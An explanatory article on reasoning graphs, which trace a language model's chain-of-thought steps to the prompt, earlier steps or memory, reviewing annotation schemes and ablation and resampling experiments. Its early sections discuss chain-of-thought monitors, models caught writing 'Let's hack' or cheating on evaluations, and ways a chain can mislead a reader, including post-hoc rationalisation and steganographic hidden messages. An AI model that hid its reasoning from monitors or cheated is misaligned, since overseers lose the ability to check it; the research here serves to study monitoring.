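# Reasoning graphs: tracing the steps of a model's chain of thought to earlier steps, memory or the prompt

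## The parts of a chain of thought and the meaning of a reasoning graph

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes as it works towards an answer. Developers train reasoning models to write this text at length before answering a question or taking an action. Each step in the chain is usually a sentence or part of one, and it makes a claim or does some work, such as a calculation or a check. A reasoning graph is a drawing of the chain in which each step is a point, called a node, and arrows run from each step to the later steps that depend on it. Some graphs also have nodes for the prompt, which is all the text the model is given before it starts to reason, including any documents and hints. Researchers draw these graphs to find out where each step came from and whether the written reasoning matches what produced the answer.

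This matters in practice because people use chains of thought to check on models. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, review transcripts manually to make sure that cheating has not inflated the published results, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Much of the reading is automated. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that read a model's chain and flag suspicious passages, so that a developer can block the response, replace it or examine it more closely. Such monitors can work because misbehaving models have often written down what they were doing, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". AI models already monitor other models in companies, outside organisations and governments, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates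 AI systems. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors the full record of the model's internal work, including its chains, and finds Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

Tracing a chatbot's claims to their sources also matters to customers. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, begin with Air Canada, which became liable for its chatbot's false advice about bereavement fares. Had the airline known whether the chatbot took its rule from company policy or from memory, it could have checked the rule in time. But outsiders often cannot read the chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, reported that in May 2026 OpenAI's reasoning models returned only summaries of their chains, and some of Anthropic's models returned no reasoning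 text unless the user changed a setting. A graph drawn from a summary shows the steps in the summary, not those in the full chain.

### How a model writes, and where a step can come from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. It takes in the whole text so far, meaning the prompt and everything it has already written, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one of these, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text. Then the model runs again on a text that is now one token longer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

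S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)),

where S(0) is the prompt, M(S(k)) is the token that the model produces from the text S(k), and ⊕ means "add to the end".

Only the text carries information from one round to the next. (Models keep some intermediate results in a cache to save time, but they could recompute them from the text.) Levy and colleagues compare this to a person with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to the board before each reset. The person would write down intermediate results but do some of the work in their head, and they might use abbreviations that only they understand, so an onlooker could easily misread the board.

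The structure of leading models gives a reason to think that they use the written chain of thought in their computation. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks in which information passes upwards through a stack of layers. Korbak and colleagues point out that a result computed in a late layer can get back to the early layers only through a written token. A long enough series of computations, each needing the one before, therefore has to pass through the chain at some point. This argument doesn't establish how much the meaning of the words contributes. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models reason, discusses experiments that replace the reasoning text with filler such as dots. According to the survey, the results suggest that the extra passes through the layers, one for each token, may matter more than what the tokens mean.

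In every round, the model can use the text and its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The text consists of the prompt and the chain so far, so a step has three possible sources: the prompt, earlier steps, and recall, which means producing a fact from the weights rather than from the text. Researchers often call knowledge in the weights parametric and knowledge in the text contextual. Source attribution means deciding which source a step came from, and the answer may well be a mixture. Even a simple multiplication takes its numbers from the text and the ability to multiply from the weights.

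### The falling object

Suppose the prompt reads: "A 3 kg object falls 20 m. How fast is it moving when it lands?" The model writes this chain:

1. The acceleration due to gravity is g = 9.8 m/s².
2. For an object that falls from rest, v² = 2gh.
3. So v² = 2 × 9.8 × 20 = 392.
4. So v ≈ 19.8 m/s.

Apart from the question, the prompt supplies two nodes, the mass of 3 kg and the height of 20 m. The steps g = 9.8 and v² = 2gh have no incoming arrows because the prompt doesn't state them and the model had to recall them. The step v² = 392 has three incoming arrows, from the height, g = 9.8 and the formula, and one outgoing arrow to the answer, v ≈ 19.8 m/s. The mass has no outgoing arrow because the chain doesn't use it. The answer doesn't depend on it, since heavy and light objects land at the same speed without air resistance. If the model had started from the energy equation mgh = ½mv² and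 cancelled the m, the mass would have had an outgoing arrow, so different chains of thought for the same problem can have different graphs.

Researchers differ over whether a reasoning graph should include the prompt. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the user's text its own nodes. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) treats the problem as background that every step can use, so the unused mass would not appear in its kind of graph.

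In both cases the drawing is a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that each link points one way, and "acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A loop would require some step to depend on a later one, but, as Liu and colleagues observe, a model that writes from left to right can use only the prompt and the steps it has already written. Chains do return to earlier steps, but this doesn't create a loop. If the model wrote "wait, let me check the 392" and multiplied again, the check would be a new node with an arrow from the old result.

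If the prompt also stated that g = 9.8 m/s² and the model wrote exactly the same four steps, it could have copied the figure from the prompt or recalled it from memory as before, or both sources could have made the same token more likely. No reader can tell these cases apart, because the chain is identical in all of them.

Anyone who labels steps needs a convention for distinguishing recalled facts from restatements. Lee and colleagues label a step as a recalled fact only if the information appears nowhere earlier in the text, and otherwise as a restatement. The label for the line "g = 9.8" therefore depends on whether the prompt already gives that value. The convention is a sensible way to record what information was available in the text, but it cannot establish whether the model used the text or its memory.

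Brink and colleagues object to testing where a fact comes from by putting a false value in the prompt, say g = 9.5, and seeing whether the chain follows it. They argue that this confuses the source of a fact with how a model resolves a conflict between sources. A model that follows the prompt when it disagrees with memory may still use memory when the two agree. They instead build examples in which only one source is available, deleting a name from the passage if the model can recall it without help and leaving it in otherwise.

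### Written and measured dependence

All the arrows in the falling-object graph came from reading the steps. The line v² = 392 uses a value for g, and an earlier line states one, so a reader connects them. This link is a written dependence, in which one step states a premise that another uses. Liu and colleagues, who call such dependence "semantically inferred", define the parents of a step as a smallest set of earlier steps from which, together with the problem, the step follows. For v² = 392, the parents are g = 9.8 and v² = 2gh. If the prompt also states that g = 9.8, a strict reading of the definition removes that step from the set, because the problem already supplies the value.

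To find measured dependence, a researcher changes one step and checks whether this changes what the model writes later. For example, the researcher could replace v² = 392 with v² = 400 and let the model continue. If it writes 20 m/s, the answer depended on the altered line. If it still writes 19.8 m/s, the model may have been using something else, or it may have corrected the error by redoing the multiplication. A careful experiment has to separate these possibilities.

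Reading a chain of thought cannot replace such tests. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines necessity as the property that a model's answer causally depends on its chain, and states that this "cannot be read off transcripts alone". Written and causal dependence can differ in either direction. The text may link v² = 392 to the answer even though the model never used that step to produce it. Conversely, if changing the mass in the prompt from 3 kg to 30 kg altered the final speed while the written steps kept their form, the mass would be affecting the answer through a link the text doesn't show.

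### Faithfulness, correctness and completeness

A chain of thought is faithful when the basis it presents for the answer is what the model relied on to produce that answer. The usual reference is Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition, which Zaman and Srivastava (2025) summarise in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* as alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process.

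A chain can be correct and still unfaithful. If someone left a line from the answer key, "19.8 m/s", in the prompt, the model could settle on this figure at once and then write the four steps above. Every step would be true and every inference valid, but the model would have given the same answer without them. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this post-hoc rationalisation and list it as one of three ways in which a chain can be unfaithful. The second is scaffolding, where the model needs the computation that comes with writing more tokens but the words do not reflect that computation. The third is steganography, where the choice or order of words carries a hidden message.

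Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers to show how text can support a computation while misleading a reader. This sequence, which turns up in counting problems, begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each number after the first can be calculated from those before it. A program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its notes would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and it would still arrive at 42. They conclude that researchers should treat a chain of thought as the stored state of a computation, not as an explanation. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains are incomplete, but they expect models trained on human writing to use words by default much as people do, and they think even a partial record is worth monitoring. OpenAI reports no evidence so far of steganographic reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, which somewhat supports Korbak and colleagues' view but has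 no bearing on rationalisation or scaffolding.

The reverse case is a faithful chain with a wrong answer. For example, a model might misremember the formula as v² = gh, compute v² = 196, take the root and wrongly answer 14 m/s. If the model really did use each line to get the next, the chain is an accurate account of how the mistake came about. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for judging single chains, counts a chain as faithful if it truthfully represents the model's genuine reasoning, even if that reasoning is flawed. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) requires a faithful process to be correct in its procedure as well as causally tied to the answer, so the 14 m/s chain would not qualify under its definition.

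It seems better to define faithfulness without reference to correctness, if only because researchers can then measure how the two are related. Liu and colleagues did this for five models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require combining several facts. They found no consistent link. For the largest model, wrong answers were slightly more faithful than right ones on both mathematics sets, but less faithful on the questions that require combining facts.

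A chain of thought is faithful if the model used the basis that the chain presents, and complete if the chain leaves out nothing else that the model used.

The falling-object chain is incomplete because it leaves out the assumption that air resistance can be ignored, but the omission is harmless. Jia and colleagues test completeness formally by requiring that, given the chain, the prompt add almost no further information about the answer. They count completeness as part of faithfulness, whereas Zaman and Srivastava treat the two separately. This choice determines how to classify a chain that omits a hint that influenced the answer. Misstating reasoning and omitting it call for different warnings, and one of the prompts in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives both. It instructs a model to write nothing that does not represent its true reasoning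 and to leave out nothing that was causally important.

### Terms for the experiments

Ablation means removing or masking a piece of text, or a part of the network, to see what changes. A researcher might hide the line g = 9.8 from the model and let it continue. Resampling means having the model rewrite a step and its continuation many times to see how often the outcome changes. If a hundred new versions of step 2 differ in wording and formulas, and 95 of them still lead to 19.8 m/s, the original version of step 2 had little influence on the answer.

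Often the final answer stays the same and only the model's confidence in it changes. Researchers then compare probabilities, commonly with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all outcomes. Suppose that after "v ≈" the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "19.8" and 0.1 to everything else, and that masking the line v² = 392 changes these to 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so their order matters. If masking the mass left the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence would be 0. Jia and colleagues use the measure to compare a model's answer probabilities when everything is available to it with its probabilities when the chain, or the prompt,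 is hidden.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. Brink and colleagues' simplest probe multiplies each number in the last layer by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the model is recalling a fact rather than reading it from the passage. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

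A judge model is a language model that labels or grades another model's text. Judges make large studies affordable, but they make errors. Zaman and Srivastava used one to label whether chains of thought acknowledged a hint, and its labels matched their manual ones 80% of the time.

Unlike a reasoning graph, an attribution graph maps which internal features of a network influenced which others while the model produced a single token. For the falling object, it could show what happened inside the network as the model wrote the "392" in step 3. The reasoning graph represents that step as one node with three incoming arrows.

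## Graphs read from the text of the reasoning

Researchers build most reasoning graphs from the text alone. They split the chain into steps, label each step by its function, and identify which earlier steps it uses. A person can do this, but a long chain has hundreds of steps, so researchers usually have a judge model do it and check a sample by hand. Some models write their own graph as a program, but here a person or judge model draws the graph from the finished text, so all its arrows are written dependences.

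### Premises in short chains

The simplest graphs have one kind of arrow, from a premise to the step that needs it. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it and has no spare members. Let F(s | P) be 1 if a reader can verify step s from the set P, and 0 otherwise. Then P must satisfy

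F(s | P) = 1, and F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P.

For v² = 392, this gives the same two steps as Liu and colleagues' definition of parents. But a judge could use prior knowledge of g to verify the line without the step g = 9.8, so the definition works only if the judge doesn't use its own knowledge.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared two ways of asking a judge for premises. In one, the judge is given the question, the chain so far and the next step, and lists all the premises at once. In the other, it checks each pair of steps separately, which takes about n²/2 queries for a chain of n steps. The pairwise method needed more queries and generally did worse, because the judges marked indirect links as direct ones. In the falling-object chain, this would mean drawing an arrow from g = 9.8 straight to the answer, although g affects the answer through v² = 392.

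When asked for all the premises at once, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B found 98% of them in chains for school word problems and 97% in chains for competition problems. But about 19% of the premises it proposed for the word problems were wrong, as were about 30% for the competition problems. OpenAI's o1-preview produced the reference answers. Two of the researchers checked 71 of its premise annotations and found discrepancies in four.

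These graphs are meant to help find mistakes. Suppose the model misremembers g as 9.5, and so writes v² = 380 and v ≈ 19.5. The last two steps follow correctly from a wrong premise. Mukherjee and colleagues call such steps accumulation errors. Their method checks each step for mistakes made in the step itself, then follows the arrows from any wrong step to the otherwise correct steps that depend on it. In word-problem chains with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12% of accumulation errors when it read the whole chain, and 58% when it worked with premises it had identified itself. However, the share of correct steps it recognised as correct fell from 97% to 89%.

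### Grouping the steps of long chains

A reasoning model's chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, with false starts and repeated checks, and a graph with a node for every sentence is hard to read. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, therefore merge neighbouring passages before building the graph. They split the chain at blank lines and ask a judge model for several ways to group the pieces. They keep the grouping that scores best on three criteria: passages within a group are similar in meaning, neighbouring groups differ, and groups are a reasonable length.

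Each group becomes a node. For every pair, the judge then labels the earlier node as supporting, contradicting or independent of the later one. Xiong and colleagues repeat this until the proportions of the three labels settle. They subtract the share of "contradicting" labels from the share of "supporting" labels, and draw a supporting arrow if the result is at least 0.4 or a contradicting arrow if it is −0.3 or lower.

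They describe the finished graph with four numbers. If each line of the falling-object chain is a node and the prompt is left out, the graph has four nodes and three arrows. Its four numbers are as follows.

| Measure | Definition | Falling object |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration density | arrows ÷ (nodes × (nodes − 1)) | 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 |
| Branching ratio | share of nodes with more than one outgoing arrow | 0 |
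| Convergence ratio | share of nodes with more than one incoming arrow | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Linearity | share of nodes with at most two arrows in total | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |

Xiong and colleagues tested three models on graduate-level science questions, using prompts with no worked examples, short ones or long ones. Accuracy correlated with the reasoning graphs' density (0.68), branching (0.67) and convergence (0.68). Worked examples made the graphs more linear and the answers less accurate.

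All three correlations can be reproduced from the nine averages in the paper, one for each model with each kind of prompt, so they don't show that a denser chain is more likely to be right than a sparser one for the same question. A larger model may both write denser chains and know more science. Even among these averages, higher density didn't always go with higher accuracy. The largest model, given long worked examples, had a density of 0.069 and answered 50.1% of questions correctly, while the smallest, given no worked examples, had a density of 0.117 and answered 44.5% correctly.

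### Labels for steps and arrows

Arrows for support and contradiction cannot show that a step is a plan, a doubt or a second attempt. ReasoningFlow, a scheme by Lee and colleagues, has eight labels for the model's steps and a ninth, Context, for text from the user, including any retrieved documents and tool output. The examples below could appear in the falling-object problem.

| Label | What the text does | Example |
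|---|---|---|
| Context | comes from the user | "A 3 kg object falls 20 m." |
| Planning | states what to do next | "Let me find the speed from the height." |
| Fact | gives knowledge independent of the prompt and earlier steps | "g = 9.8 m/s²." |
| Reasoning | derives something new from earlier nodes | "So v² = 392." |
| Restatement | repeats or paraphrases earlier text | "The object falls 20 m." |
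| Assumption | adopts a premise that may be false | "Suppose there is no air resistance." |
| Example | illustrates a general idea | "A drop of 5 m, say, gives about 10 m/s." |
| Reflection | comments on earlier steps | "That seems plausible." |
| Conclusion | proposes an answer to the question | "So v ≈ 19.8 m/s." |

A node is usually one sentence. If two halves of a sentence serve different purposes, such as giving a result and then proposing to check it, each half becomes a node. The 14 types of arrow fall into four families.

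| Family | Types of arrow |
|---|---|
| Reason | *infer* (premise to result), *execute* (plan to the step that carries it out), *restate* (original to repetition), *elaborate-fact* (general fact to a more specific one), *exemplify* (idea to example) |
| Plan | *proceed* (a step to the plan it motivates), *verify* (a step to the plan to check it), *decompose* (plan to a smaller part of it), *backtrack* (abandoned plan to its alternative) |
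| Reflect | *positive*, *negative* and *uncertain* (a step to a comment that approves, rejects or doubts it) |
| Validate | *support* (a claim to a later one that reaches the same result independently), *attack* (a claim to a later one that contradicts or corrects it) |

The falling-object chain has only *infer* arrows. If the model then wrote "Let me check the 392" and multiplied again, a *verify* arrow would run from v² = 392 to that planning sentence, and an *execute* arrow would run from that sentence to the new multiplication. If the model got 392 again, a *support* arrow would connect the two results.

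Lee and colleagues applied the scheme manually to 31 chains with about 2,100 steps, and automatically to 1,260 chains with about 247,700 steps. The larger set contains the responses of five models to 252 prompts: 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 24 debating topics. Judge models from Google's Gemini family cut these chains into steps, then labelled and linked the steps. To make the links, the judge took one step at a time and looked for a minimal set of earlier nodes that covered everything the step needed. It could use only the arrow types that the step's label allows. For example, a *positive* arrow can end only at a Reflection.

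The average number of nodes ranged from 29 for one model on the debating topics to 456 for another on the mathematics problems. The average number of incoming arrows per node stayed between 1.3 and 2.0 for every model and task. So even in very long chains, a typical step draws on one or two others.

The labels also show how often each kind of behaviour occurs. The reasoning models checked an intermediate step about 19 times per chain and a proposed final answer about six times. When they explicitly corrected an intermediate step, the judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct. On the mathematics and science questions, 78% of the steps that received a positive comment were correct, compared with 66% for uncertain comments and 46% for negative ones. A monitor could use such comments as a warning of mistakes, at least in models like these.

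### Agreement between annotators

Four of the researchers annotated the 31 chains, with two working separately on each. Lee and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.885 for the labels and 0.919 for the arrows, where each pair of nodes counted as either unlinked or linked by one of the 14 types. Both figures are high, but the annotators had helped to develop the scheme and worked from the same pre-cut text, so the test did not measure agreement on where to divide the sentences or how consistently outsiders would apply the scheme.

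The judge models did less well, especially on arrows. Lee and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of human annotations that the judge found with the share of its annotations that were right. The best F1 was 0.865 for labels and 0.646 for arrows, whose type also had to match. The stronger judge failed repeatedly on 289 of the 1,260 chains, so a smaller model, which had scored 0.583 for arrows, annotated those.

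In a separate check, a person corrected the automatic annotations of 30 chains, which gave scores of 0.909 for labels and 0.869 for arrows. People who start from a finished graph tend to accept borderline arrows they wouldn't have drawn themselves, and Lee and colleagues expect lower agreement if people annotate from scratch. The score of 0.646 is therefore a better guide to how far a single automatic arrow can be trusted. Averages over thousands of arrows may still be useful if the mistakes are not all in the same direction.

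### What becomes of wrong steps

With a graph of the whole chain, a researcher can follow a wrong step forwards and see whether the answer depends on it. Lee and colleagues did this for three reasoning models on the mathematics and science questions. On average, 79.6% of wrong steps had no path to any proposed answer, 6.0% led to a right answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

These percentages give equal weight to six combinations of model and question set, although one combination had 61 wrong steps and another had 3,398. Pooling all 8,134 wrong steps gives about 83%, 6% and 11%. Either way, most wrong steps in these chains are dead ends. This isn't true of every kind of model. DeepSeek-V3 has no special training in long reasoning, and 60% of its wrong steps on the science questions fed into wrong answers, compared with only 10% on the mathematics problems.

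Missing arrows could have produced the same result, since a step looks unused if the judge overlooks its links. The researchers therefore inspected 30 of the unused steps and found that a missing arrow explained 10% of them. In 40%, the model had switched to another approach, and in 33% it had corrected a mistake. The rest belonged to rejected assumptions or were irrelevant facts.

The division between the two smaller groups is less reliable. When Lee and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 annotate one model's mathematics chains again, the share of unused mistakes barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share carried into wrong answers fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the share followed by right answers rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. The judge also identifies mistakes imperfectly. The researchers fully agreed with it on 94 of the 153 steps it had marked as wrong, partly agreed on 29, and rejected the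 other 30.

Lee and colleagues call a mistake "faithful" if it leads to a wrong answer and "neglected" if it leads to a right one. Since the paths come from reading the text, these labels describe the written argument. If a chain wrongly gave v² = 400 and then the correct v ≈ 19.8 m/s, the mistake would count as neglected whether the model had silently corrected it or never used that line.

### Predicting failure from the shape of the graph

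If mistakes affect how the steps are arranged, it may be possible to predict a wrong answer from the arrangement alone. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a system called CoT2Graph. A program cuts the chain at words such as "therefore", "however" and "wait", and merges any piece shorter than 100 characters with the next. A small judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, then classifies the link between every pair of steps as inference, background knowledge, observation, reflection on the reasoning, repetition or no link, and rates its strength from 0 to 10.

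The cutting rule is so coarse that it would merge the first three lines of the falling-object chain into one node, combining the two recalled facts with the calculation that uses them. The "background knowledge" type doesn't separate sources either, because it covers general facts, assumptions and context.

These graphs can contain loops, unlike the ones described so far. CoT2Graph merges repeated steps, so if a model writes a result, checks it and writes it again, arrows run from the merged node to the check and back. Because the merged node represents steps at two points in the chain, a loop doesn't mean that any step depended on a later one.

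A graph neural network, which takes a graph as input, then predicts whether the final answer is correct. It receives the positions of the steps and the types and strengths of the arrows, but none of the text. Banfi and colleagues compared it with a predictor that uses only the length of the chain and with an earlier method that arranges the chain as a tree. The table gives the share of correct predictions on graduate-level science questions.

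| Model that wrote the chains | Length only | Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The shape of the graph therefore carries some information beyond length, but not much. For the first model, CoT2Graph leads the tree method by 2.3 points, which equals the standard deviation of CoT2Graph's accuracy across different splits of the data. Tests that withheld one type of arrow at a time are also hard to interpret, because accuracy fell further when only the inference arrows' type was hidden (to 63.0%) than when all the types were hidden (to 66.1%).

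The predictor can also help choose between answers. Banfi and colleagues had the first model write five chains for each of 600 questions. A typical chain was right 43.2% of the time, and picking the chain that CoT2Graph rated highest raised this to 54.5%. Picking a correct chain whenever there was one would have raised it to 68.3%.

To find out which steps the predictions relied on, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that preserved each prediction. In chains predicted to be correct, the important nodes were mostly in the first quarter, where the model sets out the problem and plans. In chains predicted to fail, they were towards the middle and often had many incoming arrows. Banfi and colleagues point out that these results explain the predictor, not the language model. Steps with many incoming arrows may cause mistakes, or they may just be common in long attempts at hard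 questions.

The same kind of network recognised about 66% of redundant steps but only about 8% of the steps that a judge had marked as hallucinated, meaning that they contained a miscalculation or an unsupported claim. This may be because such errors can leave the graph unchanged. In the falling-object example, if the model misremembers the formula as v² = gh, the nodes and arrows stay the same and the mistake appears only in the text.

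### Checking claims and merging chains

To decide which parts of an answer to believe, a reader needs to know whether each claim follows from the others. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model used the links in its text. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) use graphs to delete doubtful claims without leaving gaps in the argument. They call an answer coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and a body of accepted knowledge.

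In the method of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o splits the answer into claims and draws the arrows between them, and a scoring rule gives each claim a risk of being wrong. The method keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on. A filter that treated claims separately might delete v² = 392 but keep v ≈ 19.8 m/s, which depends on it.

To set the filter's cut-off, the researchers run it on n questions whose claims people have already judged. They choose the cut-off so that the filtered answers are coherently factual at the desired rate, 1 − α, where α is the risk they allow. If new questions resemble these, the chance that a filtered answer is coherently factual lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). On mathematics problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping at least 80% of the original claims.

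These graphs don't show whether a claim came from the prompt or from memory. In the ideal graph that Rubin-Toles and colleagues define, all support starts from a single node that combines the question with accepted knowledge, so the height of 20 m and the value of g would have the same origin. The graphs that GPT-4o draws in practice don't have this node.

Graphs can also be used to combine several chains for the same prompt. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CRAFT, a system that samples five chains on the theory that sound steps recur while mistakes vary. It removes steps with unusual vocabulary, turns each chain into a graph and overlays the five graphs. CRAFT gives each link a score between 0 and 1 in every chain where it appears and 0 in the others, then deletes links that average below 0.3. A model then writes a new chain by working through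 the remaining nodes in order. Ling and colleagues report higher accuracy on logic and mathematics problems.

A link found in only one of the five chains can average at most 0.2, so it always disappears, even if it is valid. If four falling-object chains used v² = 2gh and one started from the energy equation, the links found only in the energy argument would be lost. A mistake would probably survive if four chains misremembered the formula in the same way. The merged graph shows what the model tends to write for a prompt, but it doesn't record how any of the five original answers came about. The new chain is a sixth text with its own origins.

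### What the label "Fact" establishes

Of all these schemes, ReasoningFlow comes closest to source attribution, because it has separate labels for the user's text, repetition and knowledge from memory. Annotators assign the memory label, Fact, by elimination. A step that uses or mentions anything from earlier nodes is Reasoning, and a claim that is neither Reasoning nor a restatement is a Fact. Lee and colleagues' instructions allow a Fact to have no incoming arrows.

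Both g = 9.8 and v² = 2gh pass. The annotator observes only that nothing in the text supports these lines, and infers that they came from memory. The inference is strong for g, since no calculation with 3 kg and 20 m yields 9.8. It is weaker in other cases. The annotation guide gives "2^10 is 1024" as an example of a commonsense fact, but a model could have worked that out by repeated doubling without writing down the steps.

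Elimination also can't distinguish what the model knows from what it makes up. If the model wrote g = 9.5, the line would have just as little support in the text and would also be labeled a Fact. The instructions for splitting up chains of thought give a speed of light that is wrong by about 40 km/s as an example of an "externally verifiable fact".

The label also misses recalled facts that the model doesn't state in a separate step. Suppose the model writes only "v² = 2 × 9.8 × 20 = 392, so v ≈ 19.8 m/s". It still has to recall the formula and the value of g, as before, but the first part uses the 20 m from the prompt, so it counts as Reasoning. The graph then contains no Facts. The number of Facts therefore depends partly on how much the model spells out, and a researcher who used it to measure reliance on memory would get too low a figure for terse models.

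The arrows have a similar limit, because readers draw them from the text alone. Two careful readers of the falling-object chain will connect the height, g and the formula to v² = 392, and that line to the answer, even if the chain is a post-hoc rationalisation. An agreement of 0.919 is therefore evidence that readers see the same connections in the text, but not that the model used them. When Lee and colleagues compared their arrows with scores from an experiment that masks steps, the two matched poorly.

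## Experiments that change or remove steps

To find out whether a model uses its chain of thought, a researcher can damage the chain and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter chat model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one experiment, they cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. In another, they had a different model put a mistake into one sentence and let the chat model continue from there.

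One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, and asked what percentage of the population have at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and correctly gave 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20% in a sentence of the chain, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It used the altered figure even though the prompt still gave the correct one.

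The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model relied on its chain more on logic puzzles than on any other task except algebra, yet the chain raised accuracy on those puzzles by only one percentage point. Replacing the whole chain with dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that extra passes through the layers alone did not help this model.

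Lanham and colleagues caution that whether the answer was settled in advance does not determine whether a chain is faithful. They also report results for whole tasks, on chains that average four sentences. But a researcher drawing a graph of a chain with hundreds of sentences needs to know which sentences matter.

### Resampling a sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured the influence of each sentence in much longer chains. A judge model first sorted the sentences into eight categories. The examples below could appear in a chain of thought about the falling-object problem.

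| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem setup | "I need the speed at which the object lands." |
| Plan generation | "I'll ignore air resistance." |
| Fact retrieval | "g = 9.8 m/s²." |
| Active computation | "v² = 2 × 9.8 × 20 = 392." |
| Uncertainty management | "Wait, does the mass matter?" |
| Result consolidation | "So I have v² and need its square root." |
| Self checking | "Let me verify: 19.8² is about 392." |
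| Final answer emission | "The answer is 19.8 m/s." |

The chains came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, working on ten competition mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The researchers took one chain with a right answer and one with a wrong answer for each problem. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences. Computation made up 32.7% of the sentences, fact retrieval 20.1%, planning 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%.

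They first tried forcing early answers, as Lanham and colleagues had. They interrupted the model after each sentence, asked for the answer 100 times, and compared the results with those from just before the sentence. Computations mattered most by this measure. But the measure can miss the effect of an early plan. The plan may lead reliably to the right calculation, but a model that has to answer straight after the plan hasn't done that calculation yet.

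Resampling avoids this by letting the model finish. For a sentence S, the researchers keep everything before it and have the model write 100 continuations with S in place and 100 without it. In the runs without S, the model writes some other sentence, T, at that point. T often just rewords S, so they keep only the runs in which a numerical measure of similarity shows that the meaning differs. The counterfactual importance of S is

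importance(S) = KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ],

where p(A) is the distribution of final answers with S in place, A′ is the final answer without it, and T ≉ S means that T differs from S in meaning.

Suppose the falling-object chain begins with the plan "I'll ignore air resistance", and 97% of continuations give 19.8 m/s. If only 50% do so when the model writes a different plan, the plan's importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.97) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.03), or about 1.08. If the model instead replaces v² = 2gh with the energy equation and the share falls only from 97% to 95%, the formula's importance is about 0.006.

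In the experiment, planning and uncertainty-management sentences had higher average importance than computation and fact-retrieval sentences. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits need four binary digits each, making 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The share of continuations that reached the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. This rise did not show up when the model was forced to answer immediately instead of continuing to reason.

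Fact retrieval can score low even when the answer depends on the recalled fact. If the model writes something else in place of "g = 9.8 m/s²", it can recall the value a line later or put it straight into the calculation, and the answer stays the same. A recalled fact scores high only if the model could easily have written something with different consequences, such as v² = gh. The measure therefore finds points where the chain might have gone another way, and these are rarely facts that the model knows well.

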